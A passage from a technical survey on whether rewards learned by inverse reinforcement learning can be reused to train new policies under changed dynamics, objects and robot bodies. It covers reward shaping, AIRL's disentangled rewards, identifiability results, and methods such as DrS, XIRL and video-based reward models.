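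For example, suppose a reward model gives 10 for reaching the bowl, 0.05 for each step in a certain corner of the hallway, and 0 elsewhere. Staying in the corner for all 30 steps is worth about 1.3, and reaching the bowl after 20 steps is worth about 8.2. A planner heads for the bowl, but a learner that has never reached it has received reward only in the corner, so it stays there. The reward is correct in the new house but hard to learn from. This is not reward hacking, because the policy with the highest score is still the intended one.

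This bears on premise 3 of the argument for reuse, that developers can train a new policy in the new setting with acceptable resources. The agent that learned in the test environment without the map did no better than the cloned policy, scoring 8.0 per cent against 8.5. Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards do better than policies because the agent can "learn and interact within the test environment", but the large advantage of rewards comes from planning with known dynamics. That advantage is still useful because developers can often map a building before a robot works in it. Where they can't, Fu and colleagues expect better exploration methods to help.

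### Later comparisons in buildings and text worlds

Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, switched to photographs of real buildings and instructions written by people. In 11 new buildings, a cloned policy succeeded 30.0 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent for a version of Fu and colleagues' method that learned from sampled experience instead of exact planning. This reverses the earlier ranking, but it does not test reward reuse, because both policies ran in the new buildings without further training. The instructions also described routes, which makes imitation easier.

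The choice of network affected the results here too. A nearly identical reward-based method reached 30.8 per cent with an attention mechanism, which weights the words of an instruction according to the current view. Training on extra instructions that a model generated from the agent's routes raised this to 35.7 per cent, and a further million steps of practice in the new buildings raised it to 49.1 per cent. The reward model kept learning during that practice, so the last gain shows the value of training in the new buildings and isn't evidence for using a frozen reward model.

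More recent navigation studies test parts of Fu and colleagues' comparison. Policies still transfer poorly to unfamiliar conditions. *VISOR* (2026) reports that the best method mapping inputs directly to actions had a success rate of 41.3 per cent in familiar conditions and 18.3 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Rare success also still hinders learning. In *Aux-Think* (2025), hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning brought minimal gains when the starting policy seldom succeeded. *ZeroVLN* (2026) adds a reward for reducing the walkable distance to the goal, so that a policy can learn from differences between failed attempts. Like the shaping term, this reward depends on knowing the layout.

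A phone scan can supply the layout. In *One Scan is Enough*, Yu, Long and colleagues (2026) turned scans of five real sites into simulations and trained a navigation policy in them. The robot then succeeded in 85 per cent of real trials in the scanned areas, against 49 per cent when the same policy was trained on human demonstrations. In parts of the buildings outside the scans, it succeeded in 82 and 41 per cent of trials respectively. But this system calculates its reward from the building's geometry, and a planner replaces unsafe or unproductive moves during training. It therefore avoids both the noise and the exploration problem that made DQN fail, so the results don't show how well a learned reward would have worked.

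Without a layout of the house, developers can make exploration easier by starting from a policy that already succeeds sometimes. In robot manipulation, *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned rewards for gradual progress can work well for fine-tuning a pretrained policy but work poorly for training one from scratch. *ReWiND* (2025) uses its language-conditioned reward to fine-tune a pretrained policy on new instructions.

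*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) also gives a theoretical argument for planning over imitation. It considers $C$ tasks that share the same dynamics but have different rewards. A planner can use what it learns about the dynamics on every task, whereas a demonstration helps only with its own task. After $K$ training episodes, the planner's shortfall from the best possible result shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$, however many tasks there are. For any imitation learner, there is a set of tasks on which the average shortfall is at least proportional to $C/K$, up to a maximum. The planner has an advantage only when there are enough tasks and its reward can score tasks absent from training. It would lose that advantage if it had to learn each reward separately. The theorem assumes the kind of generalisation that Fu and colleagues set out to measure.

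With language models that act in text worlds, a learned reward can be tested without further policy training. *ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used ScienceWorld, where an agent moves between rooms and carries out simple experiments. A fine-tuned policy scored 18.6 alone and 28.3 with a tree search guided by a learned reward. Most of that gain seems to come from the search, since the same search scored 26.5 with a general language model as the judge. Using the learned reward to pick the best of several complete attempts scored only 20.0. These figures cover familiar tasks, so they are weak evidence about transfer.

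Xia and colleagues come closer to repeating the original comparison because they tested unfamiliar tasks. Fine-tuning a policy on one kind of task made it worse at others, while fine-tuning a reward model on one kind of task mostly improved results on others. They also reworded the available actions in a text-based household. A policy fine-tuned on the original wording fell from 61.9 per cent success to an average of 36.3 per cent across the original and five reworded versions, while an untuned policy whose attempts the reward model ranked fell only from 54.5 to 52.4 per cent. The reward model only picked the best of five finished attempts, so the difficulty that stopped DQN did not arise.

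## A moved maze wall and a disabled robot: which rewards survive a change of dynamics

The household study had demonstrations from dozens of houses, but developers often have demonstrations from only one setting. A reward learned there can explain the demonstrations perfectly and still mislead a new policy after a wall moves or a robot loses the use of its legs. A 1999 theorem about reward shaping explains why.

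### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked what a designer can add to a reward without changing the best policy. Their answer uses a potential $\Phi$, which can be any function that gives each state a number. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the shaped reward is

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best policy is the same for every choice of $\Phi$. On a route through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the second, after discounting, adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The $\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel, as do the terms for every later state, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. This is the same for all routes from the starting state, so it cannot affect which route is best. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*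 (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) also restates the converse, that if the designer does not know the dynamics, no other kind of added term is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

A shaping term of this form helped the agent explore in the household study, which Fu led two years later. But shaping is an obstacle for inverse reinforcement learning, because demonstrations of the best policy fit the true reward and all its shaped versions equally well.

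A small example shows how this can go wrong. An agent starts in state S and can go left to A or right to B. In training, the exit from A leads to the goal and the exit from B leads to a dead end. The true reward is 1 in the goal state, where the episode ends, and 0 everywhere else. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best attainable value is 1 at the goal, 0.9 at A, 0.81 at S, and 0 at B and in the dead end.

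Suppose inverse reinforcement learning returns a score for each state-action pair, equal to the true reward shaped by these values. Going left from S scores $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$, and going right scores $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0.81 = -0.81$. Every later step scores 0. For example, exiting from A scores $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0$. This reward explains the demonstrations because it makes going left the better choice.

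Now swap the exits, so that B leads to the goal and A to the dead end. The learned scores stay as they were.

| Route from S | True return, training | Learned return, training | True return, after swap | Learned return, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, through A | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, through B | 0 | −0.81 | 0.81 | −0.81 |

A policy trained on the learned reward still goes left into the dead end, whereas one trained on a reward for reaching the goal state would go right.

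The shaping theorem has not failed here. If the learned reward took the next state as an input and computed $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ from the state that the agent actually reached, the terms would still cancel. The exit from A would now score $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$ and the exit from B would score $0.9 - 0 = 0.9$, so going right would come out ahead by the correct margin of 0.81. The damage comes from scoring an action by where it used to lead. In symbols, a reward of state and action has the old transition function $T$ built into it:

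$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

When $T$ changes, the added term refers to states that the agent no longer reaches.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine designed a method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, to keep such shaping out of the reward that developers reuse. It trains a policy against a discriminator, as GAIL does, but gives the discriminator a different form:

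$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a|s)}$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the current policy chooses the action. The program computes this from the policy, so training only has to learn $f$. When the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But an output of 0.5 now means that $e^{f}$ equals $\pi$, so $f$ still contains information after training converges.

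This reward is $\log \pi(a|s)$, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. If the expert goes left 90 per cent of the time, left scores about −0.11 and right about −2.30. In the maximum entropy setting, this quantity equals the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the expert's average prospects in that state. The scores in the two-exit example are also advantages. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "heavily *entangled*" with the training environment. A new policy that maximises it copies the expert's behaviour, so reusing the reward offers little benefit over reusing the policy.

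AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The reward term $g$ takes only the current state as input. The shaping term uses a second function, $h$, as the potential. Training requires both, because a function of the current state alone gives every action the same score and so could not reproduce the expert's preference for one action over another. With $h$, the discriminator can score actions differently based on the states they lead to, so $g$ does not have to represent that preference.

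Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, as in GAIL. The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log\pi$. The $-\log\pi$ term favours varied actions. After training, developers keep $g$ as the reward model and can discard $h$.

Fu and colleagues prove that, if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and one further condition holds, a perfectly trained $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the value function plus a constant. A perfect $f$ must equal the advantage, which under deterministic dynamics is $r(s) + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. This has the same form as $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, so the proof matches $g$ with $r$ and $h$ with $V^*$.

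### Disentangled rewards and two theorems

The further condition belongs to a more general argument, which does not depend on AIRL. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward $r'$ disentangled, with respect to the true reward $r$ and a set of dynamics $\mathcal{T}$, if both rewards have the same best policy under every member of the set:

$$\pi^*_{r',T}(a|s) = \pi^*_{r,T}(a|s) \quad \text{for all } T \in \mathcal{T}$$

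This standard is demanding because it does not allow for a policy that is nearly as good. The paper leaves extending it to such policies for future work.

Suppose the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and the learned reward produces the best policy in the training environment. If the training dynamics are also decomposable, then by Theorem 5.1 the learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

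The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. If $s_1$ is linked to $s_2$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$, then $s_1$ is also linked to $s_3$.

The two-exit example fails the condition because nothing links the goal to A or B. A state-only reward of 0.9 for being in A, with no reward at the goal, would explain the training demonstrations as well as the true reward does. After the swap, it would lead the agent into the dead end. Removing actions from the reward is therefore not enough by itself.

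Now suppose the agent can also stay in place in any state before the goal. From A it can then reach either A or the goal, which links the two, and similar links connect the remaining states. The false reward no longer fits the expert's behavior, because an agent that received 0.9 for every step in A would stay there and collect a discounted total of 9, whereas the expert moves on to the goal. Fu and colleagues mention adding such self-transitions as one way to meet the condition.

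In the general proof, two state-only rewards that produce the same best policy must differ by $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s)$ for some function $f$ of the state. This difference cannot depend on the action, so every action available in a state must lead to the same value of $f$. Because the states are linked, $f$ must then be constant across all of them. The two rewards therefore differ only by a constant, which does not affect the best policy under any dynamics.

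One step of the proof needs deterministic dynamics, although the theorem does not state this. With random transitions, the actions only have to lead to the same average value of $f$. For example, if every action leads to a state drawn at random from all the states, then all states are linked, but no action makes any difference, so every state-only reward fits the demonstrations equally well. Most of these rewards would give bad results in a world where actions matter. The result on recovering the reward with AIRL explicitly assumes deterministic dynamics, so this problem does not affect it.

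Theorem 5.2 states the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. For rewards that score actions, this follows from the case where all actions lead to the same state. The true reward depends only on the state, so it scores these actions equally, and a learned reward that scores one of them higher changes the best policy. Fu and colleagues prove the theorem with a loop of three states, in which an agent following the learned reward incurs endless penalties once the destinations of two actions are swapped.

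As stated, however, the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and for those it is too strong. The true reward plus $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ is such a reward, and by the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell it has the same best policy as the true reward under all dynamics. The three-state proof does not cover this case, because its reward depends only on the state and the action. In practice, developers should be suspicious of rewards that depend on the action.

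### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested the idea in small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 in one state and 0 in all others. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered it up to a constant, while AIRL with a state-action reward recovered a shaped advantage. They then replaced the transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The policy from the state-only reward performed optimally, while the one from the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

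In the maze task, an agent moves on a flat surface towards a goal behind a wall. The way round the wall is on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward produced policies that consistently reached the goal. As in the two-exit example, the state-action rewards encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

The other task changes the robot's body. A simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, learns to run forwards, and for the test its two front legs are shrunk and made almost immovable. The gear ratio, which sets how much force the policy's commands produce at a joint, is 1 for the disabled joints and 150 for the others (Arnob, 2020, *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The healthy ant runs sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face its direction of travel and then crawl with its hind legs.

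A new policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward learned to do this and scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. A GAIL policy that had performed almost optimally in the healthy body scored −58.8 in the disabled one and did not move forwards. An earlier adversarial method, which evaluates whole sequences of behaviour instead of single steps, scored −43.4 with a state-only reward and −44.8 with a state-action reward. That method also did badly at ordinary imitation, so its failure here is weak evidence about transfer.

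The comparison with the GAIL policy is uneven, as in the grid world, because only the policy using the reused reward was trained in the new body. Comparing the two versions of AIRL is fairer. Both supplied a reward for new training in the changed setting, and they differed in whether that reward could depend on the action. The state-action version failed, so retraining alone does not explain the success of the state-only version. The run on the true reward provides a benchmark that the grid experiment lacked, and it shows that the reused reward was useful but far from perfect.

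The simplicity of the reward term $g$ may also explain some of the success at transfer. In the maze and ant tasks, $g$ was a linear function, a weighted sum of its inputs, while the shaping term was a neural network. A linear function has little capacity to store the details of a route or a gait.

### What a state-only reward leaves out

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) reran both versions of AIRL on the two tasks. The table gives each version's average score over five trials. Maze scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

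| Reward used to train the new policy | Moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.0 | 432.7 |
| AIRL, state only | −8.1 | 175.5 |
| AIRL, state and action | −19.3 | 46.1 |
| Qureshi and colleagues' method, state and action | −7.0 | 348.4 |

The two AIRL versions rank the same as in the original experiment. The disabled ant again scored about two fifths as much when trained with the state-only reward as when trained with the true reward.

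Qureshi and colleagues blame the remaining gap on restricting the reward to states. Rewards for walking and running normally include a penalty for large forces, and force is a property of the action. If two actions lead to the same state, a state-only reward must score them equally, however much force each uses. The ants trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. Theorem 5.1 does not cover the ant, because the theorem assumes a true reward that depends only on the state, and the ant's also depends on the action.

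Restricting the reward to states lowers performance even when the dynamics stay the same. In Fu and colleagues' imitation tests, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. Qureshi and colleagues found a larger gap, 1,826.3 against 121.1. Developers who choose a reward model by its results in the training environment would therefore pick the state-action version, which transfers worse.

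The last row of the table shows that a reward can include actions and still transfer. Qureshi and colleagues replace AIRL's unconstrained function $h$ with an estimate of empowerment, which measures how strongly the agent's choice of action influences the next state. They also use empowerment to keep the policy from overfitting to the demonstrations. Their reward depends on the action, so it can penalise excessive force. Its success does not conflict with Theorem 5.2, because the theorem concerns transfer to every possible dynamics, and transfer to one changed maze and one damaged robot is a much easier test.

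### Attempts to repeat the AIRL result

Other researchers had less success with AIRL. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, could not match its reported performance on the disabled ant, so they copied the figure of 130.3 from the original paper for their comparison. Their version also imitated the expert poorly in the unchanged environments, even after what they describe as tremendous tuning. It reached 19 per cent of the expert's score on HalfCheetah and at most 1 per cent on three other robots. Arnob used a variant of AIRL that solved the moved maze but failed on the disabled ant. The maze results varied widely between runs.

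Fu and colleagues trained the policy with trust region policy optimisation, which learns from fresh behaviour and limits the size of each update. The attempts by Ni and colleagues and by Arnob both replaced it with soft actor-critic, which also learns from stored past behaviour. Arnob also continued training the old policy instead of starting a new one, and observes that a policy trained on one task explores little on the next. These differences could explain the failures even if the idea of a state-only reward is sound, but the failures show that the result is sensitive to details the theorems leave out.

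Arnob offers another explanation, that the disabled ant's particular leg lengths may have favoured the original method. His results also suggest that the benchmark may be too low. Soft actor-critic trained on the true reward averaged 1,089 on the disabled ant, compared with the 315.5 that Fu and colleagues obtained. Unless the set-ups differed in some other way, such as episode length, the disabled ant can score well above 315.5, and the reused reward fell further short of the achievable score than the original comparison suggests.

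The general idea has better support than the AIRL algorithm. Ni and colleagues trained new policies for the disabled ant on state-only rewards from two other methods. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning gave 145.5. Their own method, f-IRL, which adjusts the reward until the policy visits the same states as the expert in the same proportions, gave 141.1. Its best run, with up to 50 demonstrations, reached 232.5. Neither method has a separate shaping term. (The table in *f-IRL* lists −29.9 for the transferred GAIL policy, but in Fu and colleagues' results that is the maze score.)

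Ni and colleagues think that how a reward model is trained affects whether it can be reused. Adversarial methods usually update the policy only briefly between changes to the discriminator, so the final discriminator is fitted to the latest policy and may not be useful for training another. f-IRL instead learns a single fixed reward, with the aim that a new policy trained on it to convergence would reproduce the expert's behaviour. Ni and colleagues also show that AIRL is mathematically equivalent to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning only once training reaches the optimum.

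Fu and colleagues warn that a reward "can 'forget' the signal that it gave to an earlier policy", which makes the final reward hard to use for training from scratch. To partly fix this, they kept behaviour from the previous 20 rounds of training among the discriminator's negative examples.

In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) measured how much the discriminator forgets during training. They trained GAIL on HalfCheetah, saved the discriminator at regular intervals, and used each saved copy to score behaviour of varying quality. Early discriminators recognised poor behaviour well, but the final one rewarded it more than good behaviour. A new policy starts out behaving poorly, so the final discriminator would give it misleading rewards from the first step, even if the dynamics had not changed.

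They then tested transfer on four simulated robots under altered gravity, using a measure they call reward consistency. It is how often the learned and true rewards agree, as a new policy trains on the learned reward, on whether the latest update was an improvement. State-only AIRL scored 57 per cent on the ant, 29 per cent on HalfCheetah, 56 per cent on a hopping robot and 61 per cent on a walking one. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. The state-action version scored between 24 and 53 per cent.

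Luo and colleagues' own method scored between 91 and 94 per cent with a reward that does depend on actions. It first compresses the state and the action into a code that contains as little information as possible about the next state, which makes the result of an action harder for the discriminator to predict from the code. It then averages the rewards from discriminators saved throughout training to deal with forgetting. The compression needs careful adjustment, since too much also removes information needed for the reward. The measure is also limited because each method's reward trains its own series of policies, so the methods are not scored on the same comparisons.

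*oIRL* (2020) also tested AIRL on altered ants, but it ran the trained policy directly in the new body instead of using the learned reward to train a new policy. AIRL's score of 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg, close to the original 130.3, therefore measures policy transfer and is not further evidence that the reward can be reused.

### When demonstrations determine the reward

The experiments leave open how much a reward can be learned from behaviour at all, and what extra data would help. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for experts who follow the maximum entropy model. If such an expert chooses actions with probabilities $\pi(a|s)$, the rewards that explain the behaviour are exactly those of the form

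$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. Setting $v$ to zero gives the entangled reward from the simple version of AIRL. Setting it to the true value function gives the true reward. Behaviour in one environment cannot show which choice is right, so one number for each state remains unknown.

A second expert that pursues the same reward under different dynamics can supply the missing information. The formula then holds for both experts, each with its own policy, dynamics and function $v$. Since the reward is the same, the two right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action. In a world with 16 states and 4 actions, this gives 64 equations for 32 unknown values of $v$. These equations determine the reward up to a constant if the two environments differ enough. If the environments are identical, the equations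 are redundant and the ambiguity remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that two experts with different discount factors can also be enough.

The two-exit example works the same way. A second expert, who acts after the exits have been swapped, goes right. The learned reward that scores right at −0.81 is inconsistent with this choice, so the method would have to reject it. Luo and colleagues mention an even stronger approach by Amin and Singh, in which researchers repeatedly change the environment and ask the expert for new demonstrations each time, but they consider this requirement too hard to meet in practice.

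Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assume that the expert's action probabilities are known exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the more realistic case where developers must estimate these probabilities from a limited number of demonstrations. They show that a unique solution to the equations then no longer guarantees transfer. If two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimates can produce large errors in the reward even when the solution is unique. They therefore measure how much the environments differ, using the angles between the sets of shaping terms that each one allows. They can guarantee that the reward transfers to any dynamics if it is learned from at least two experts in sufficiently different environments, but only to dynamics close to the original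 ones if it is learned from a single expert.

Even that limited guarantee seems to conflict with the worst-case result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which rules out a guarantee for a nearly identical environment. The shaping formula shows how both can be true. Suppose a learned reward contains the shaping term for the old dynamics $T$, and a new policy trains on it under the dynamics $T'$. Apart from shaping that is harmless under $T'$, the error in the reward is

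$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \left[T(s'|s,a) - T'(s'|s,a)\right]\Phi(s')$$

The error depends on both the change in the dynamics and the size of the potential. Even a tiny change in the dynamics can produce a large error unless the potential is bounded. In the two-exit example, the dynamics at A and B change completely. The formula then gives a false bonus of 0.9 for leaving A and a false penalty of 0.9 for leaving B, which is enough to reverse the agent's choice.

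According to the theory, developers benefit more from varied demonstrations than from a larger number in the same setting. The household study had this variety, but all the demonstrations in the ant experiments came from one healthy body. To get the stronger guarantee for a robot that may be damaged later, developers would need demonstrations from a second body that moves quite differently, and an expert who can control it.

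## Robot rewards reused on new objects, tasks and bodies

The disabled-ant experiment tested one task in one altered body. Robot developers more often need the same skill for hundreds of objects, and writing a reward by hand for each kind of task is slow. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) designed a reward model to be reused in this situation. They learn the reward while training a policy on one set of objects, freeze it, and then use it for relearning on other objects, training new policies from random parameters.

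DrS stands for "dense reward learning from stages". A dense reward gives feedback at almost every step, whereas a sparse reward comes only when the robot finishes the task.

### Separating success from failure

GAIL's discriminator becomes uninformative once the policy matches the expert, because GAIL labels training examples by their source. If the policy lifts a cup exactly as the expert does, its lift is still a negative example and the expert's is a positive one.

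Mu and colleagues keep the classifier but label each attempt positive if it completed the task and negative if it did not, regardless of who made it. As the policy improves, its successes are added to the positives while its early failures stay in memory as negatives, so the two classes remain distinct. Labelling by outcome also avoids the mislabelled successes that AGILE had to filter out. However, developers need a true success signal while the reward is being learned, whereas AGILE needed only examples of goal states.

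A single classifier gives weak guidance over a long task, so Mu and colleagues divide each task into stages. To move an object, for example, the robot must grasp it, carry it to the goal and then hold still. A short program, the stage indicator, determines the current stage. Each attempt goes into the memory for the furthest stage it reached. The discriminator for stage $k$ then takes attempts that went beyond stage $k$ as positives and attempts that got no further as negatives. The reward for reaching state $s'$ is

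$$R(s') = k + \alpha \tanh(D_k(s'))$$

where $k$ is the stage of $s'$, $D_k$ is the output of that stage's discriminator, and tanh compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1. Mu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1/3. A state in stage 1 therefore earns between 0.67 and 1.33, and a state in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33. Any $\alpha$ below 1/2 keeps these ranges apart, so no error by a discriminator can make an earlier stage pay more than a later one.

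This limit makes premise 4, that the reward model stays right on whatever the new policy does, much easier to satisfy. In the poster example, the detector's mistake earned the policy as much reward as the real bowl. In DrS, the stage indicators still supply $k$ when developers reuse the reward, and a discriminator's error can change the reward by at most two thirds of a point within a stage. Developers are therefore reusing a learned measure of progress together with a hand-written test of success, whereas the fruit bowl detector was a learned test of success.

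### Results on unfamiliar objects

The experiments use ManiSkill, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation. No object appears in both training and testing.

| Task | Training objects | Test objects | What the stage indicators check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object to a point in mid-air | 74 | about 1,600 | Object grasped; object near the goal; robot and object still |
| Turn on a faucet | 10 | 50 | Handle moving; handle at the target angle |
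| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 | Handle grasped; door open far enough; door still |

Mu and colleagues left out single-door cabinets because a robot can learn to open them from a sparse reward alone, by kicking the side of the door.

In all three tasks, policies trained on the reused reward learned faster and performed better than policies rewarded only with the stage number $k$. The stage number already includes the true success signal, so the improvement comes from the learned term. On moving objects and turning faucets, policies trained on the reused reward did about as well as those trained on the benchmark's hand-written dense reward. Mu and colleagues do not claim this for cabinet doors. The hand-written reward for that task has more than 100 lines of code and 20 adjustable numbers, and took its designers over a month. For DrS, the developers had to write only two checks, because the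 benchmark's success test supplied the last one.

Policies trained on rewards from two earlier methods never succeeded on the test objects. One method learned its reward only from stored data, and the new policies exploited errors in that reward. The other had already failed on the training objects, so its result is not evidence about reuse.

Mu and colleagues also tested the new labels and the stages separately, on the task of moving objects. The full version of DrS, GAIL, and a success-or-failure classifier without stages reached similar success on the training objects. Only the full version's reward could train new policies on the test objects, even though the researchers added the stage number to GAIL's reward for this test. As in the household study, success during training did not show which reward was reusable. The exact choice of stages mattered less. Two stages also worked, though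 training was slower, and loosening the threshold for "near the goal" from 2.5 to 10 centimetres made little difference.

Mu and colleagues also fine-tuned the policy from the reward-learning phase on the test objects. The learned reward gave the best results, slightly ahead of the hand-written one. But most of these experiments give the reward model exact positions and velocities, so they barely test whether it can recognise an unfamiliar object in a camera image. However, a version that used 3D point clouds performed similarly on the moving task.

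### Why keep a reward if there is already a policy?

Mu and colleagues raise this objection because a learned reward can seem to contain the same information as the trained policy. They give a small example where the two do contain the same information. It has finitely many states and actions, deterministic dynamics, a single stage and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They assume that training continues until the policy is optimal, and that the memories are large but finite, so efficient successes eventually replace inefficient ones.

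Every optimal action then appears among the successes, which keeps its score above −1. Other actions appear only among the failures, so their scores approach −1. Choosing the highest-scoring action in each state therefore reproduces the optimal policy. Mu and colleagues consider this desirable because training with such a reward requires very little exploration.

Mu and colleagues answer the objection by noting that a reward can be used to train again. If the dynamics change, developers can train a new policy on the old reward, which may be more efficient than transferring the old policy or fine-tuning it on a sparse reward. They tested this in a 17-by-17 maze by moving two gates after learning the reward. A new policy trained on the reused reward completed the task perfectly, while policies trained on a sparse reward did poorly. They say that the old policy would not have worked in the new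 maze, but they compared only newly trained policies, so the experiment does not test reward reuse against policy transfer.

They also warn that the small example "should not be hastily generalized" to robot manipulation. With continuous states and actions, the reward depends heavily on how the neural network interpolates between examples, and training may take too long to converge in practice.

The example is also a reason for caution, because it supports the objection better than the answer. A reward that scores actions highly when they were optimal under the old dynamics depends on those dynamics, as in the two-exit example. The manipulation experiments reduce this risk by scoring the state an action leads to.

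The maze reward does score actions, but its inputs include a 3-by-3 patch of the map around the agent. It favours moving through a gate when one is visible, and scores left and right almost equally when none is. The network had learned a rule about gates that applied wherever the gates were, which is why its reward transferred and the reward in the small example does not.

### Learning a reward from differently shaped agents

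*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) varies the body performing the same task, whereas DrS keeps the same robot and varies the object. In XIRL, four simulated agents sweep three blocks into a target zone on a flat surface. Three of the agents are sticks of different lengths, and the fourth is a round gripper with two movable arms. The long stick can push all the blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time. A reward for copying the long stick's movements would therefore be of little use to the gripper.

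The reward is learned from videos of successful sweeps, with no record of the actions. A network $\phi$ converts each frame into 32 numbers, called an embedding. It is trained to give similar embeddings to frames from the same point in the task, whichever agent appears in them. Each training step takes a frame from one video, finds its closest match in a second video, and then finds the closest match to that frame back in the first. The loss is the squared difference between the starting and finishing frame numbers. For example, if frame 20 leads back to frame 26, the loss is 36. The matches are weighted averages over frames, so the loss changes smoothly. The network can keep this loss low by encoding what the videos have in common, which is progress through the task.

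With $g$ for the average embedding of the videos' final frames, the reward is

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2$$

where $\kappa$ sets the scale. The reward rises towards zero as the scene comes to look like a finished one.

Zakka and colleagues held out each body in turn, trained the network on 1,000 demonstrations from each of the other three, froze it, and trained a new policy for the held-out body. The long stick needed 75,000 training steps, the medium stick 225,000, and the short stick and the gripper 500,000 each. Over five runs per body, the policies learned faster than with other learned rewards and at least as fast as with the true reward. The true reward is the fraction of blocks in the zone, so it gives no credit for approaching a block.

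This is a strong case for reusing rewards, because a policy trained for a stick has two controls and cannot operate the gripper, which has three. Mu and colleagues make the same argument about robot hands with two and three fingers but did not test it.

The test was also easy. All four agents appear in the same simple scene from the same overhead camera, and the policies receive exact positions instead of images. The network's training data included no failed attempts, although a new policy mostly fails at first. Mu and colleagues warn that policies can easily exploit rewards learned only from stored data. The policies still learned here, but a task with more ways to fail would be a harder test. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) extends the study to demonstrations that do not always succeed.

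Zakka and colleagues also learned a reward from videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated robot arm. The arm learned faster than it did with a sparse reward or with an earlier method that requires people to match frames by hand. For a pen-moving task, they recorded 93 real videos with nine kinds of manipulator, including bare hands, tweezers and kitchen tongs. In one example, the learned reward for leaving the pens in the first of two cups was about half the reward for finishing the task. They did not train a policy on the pen-task reward or run any of their policies on a real robot.

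### General-purpose reward models as judges of video

DrS and XIRL need a new reward for each kind of task. More recent reward models take a video and a written instruction, so one model can score many tasks. They build on networks already trained on large collections of images and text.

*ReWiND* trains its reward model to predict progress, so frame $t$ of a $T$-frame demonstration should score $t/T$. Demonstrations contain no failures, so *ReWiND* simulates them by playing videos backwards from a random point. A robot that has just grasped a cup then appears to drop it, and the target score falls. If a video is paired with the wrong instruction, every frame should score zero.

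In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) score a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (perfect completion). They create examples of failure by cutting successful videos short or by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is to clean the pot. The training set has 45,072 examples. The test set has 2,831 examples that people checked, with task descriptions that do not appear in training. Most of the robots do appear in training, so the test set tests new tasks more than new bodies.

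Their model with 8 billion parameters had an average error of 0.665 points, the lowest of 22 models available by the end of 2025. GPT-5 mini's error was 0.691, and that of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, was 0.906. The 8-billion-parameter model's error was 0.10 on one collection of pick-and-place videos but 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot. Removing the manufactured failures raised the error of a smaller version from 0.845 to 1.450.

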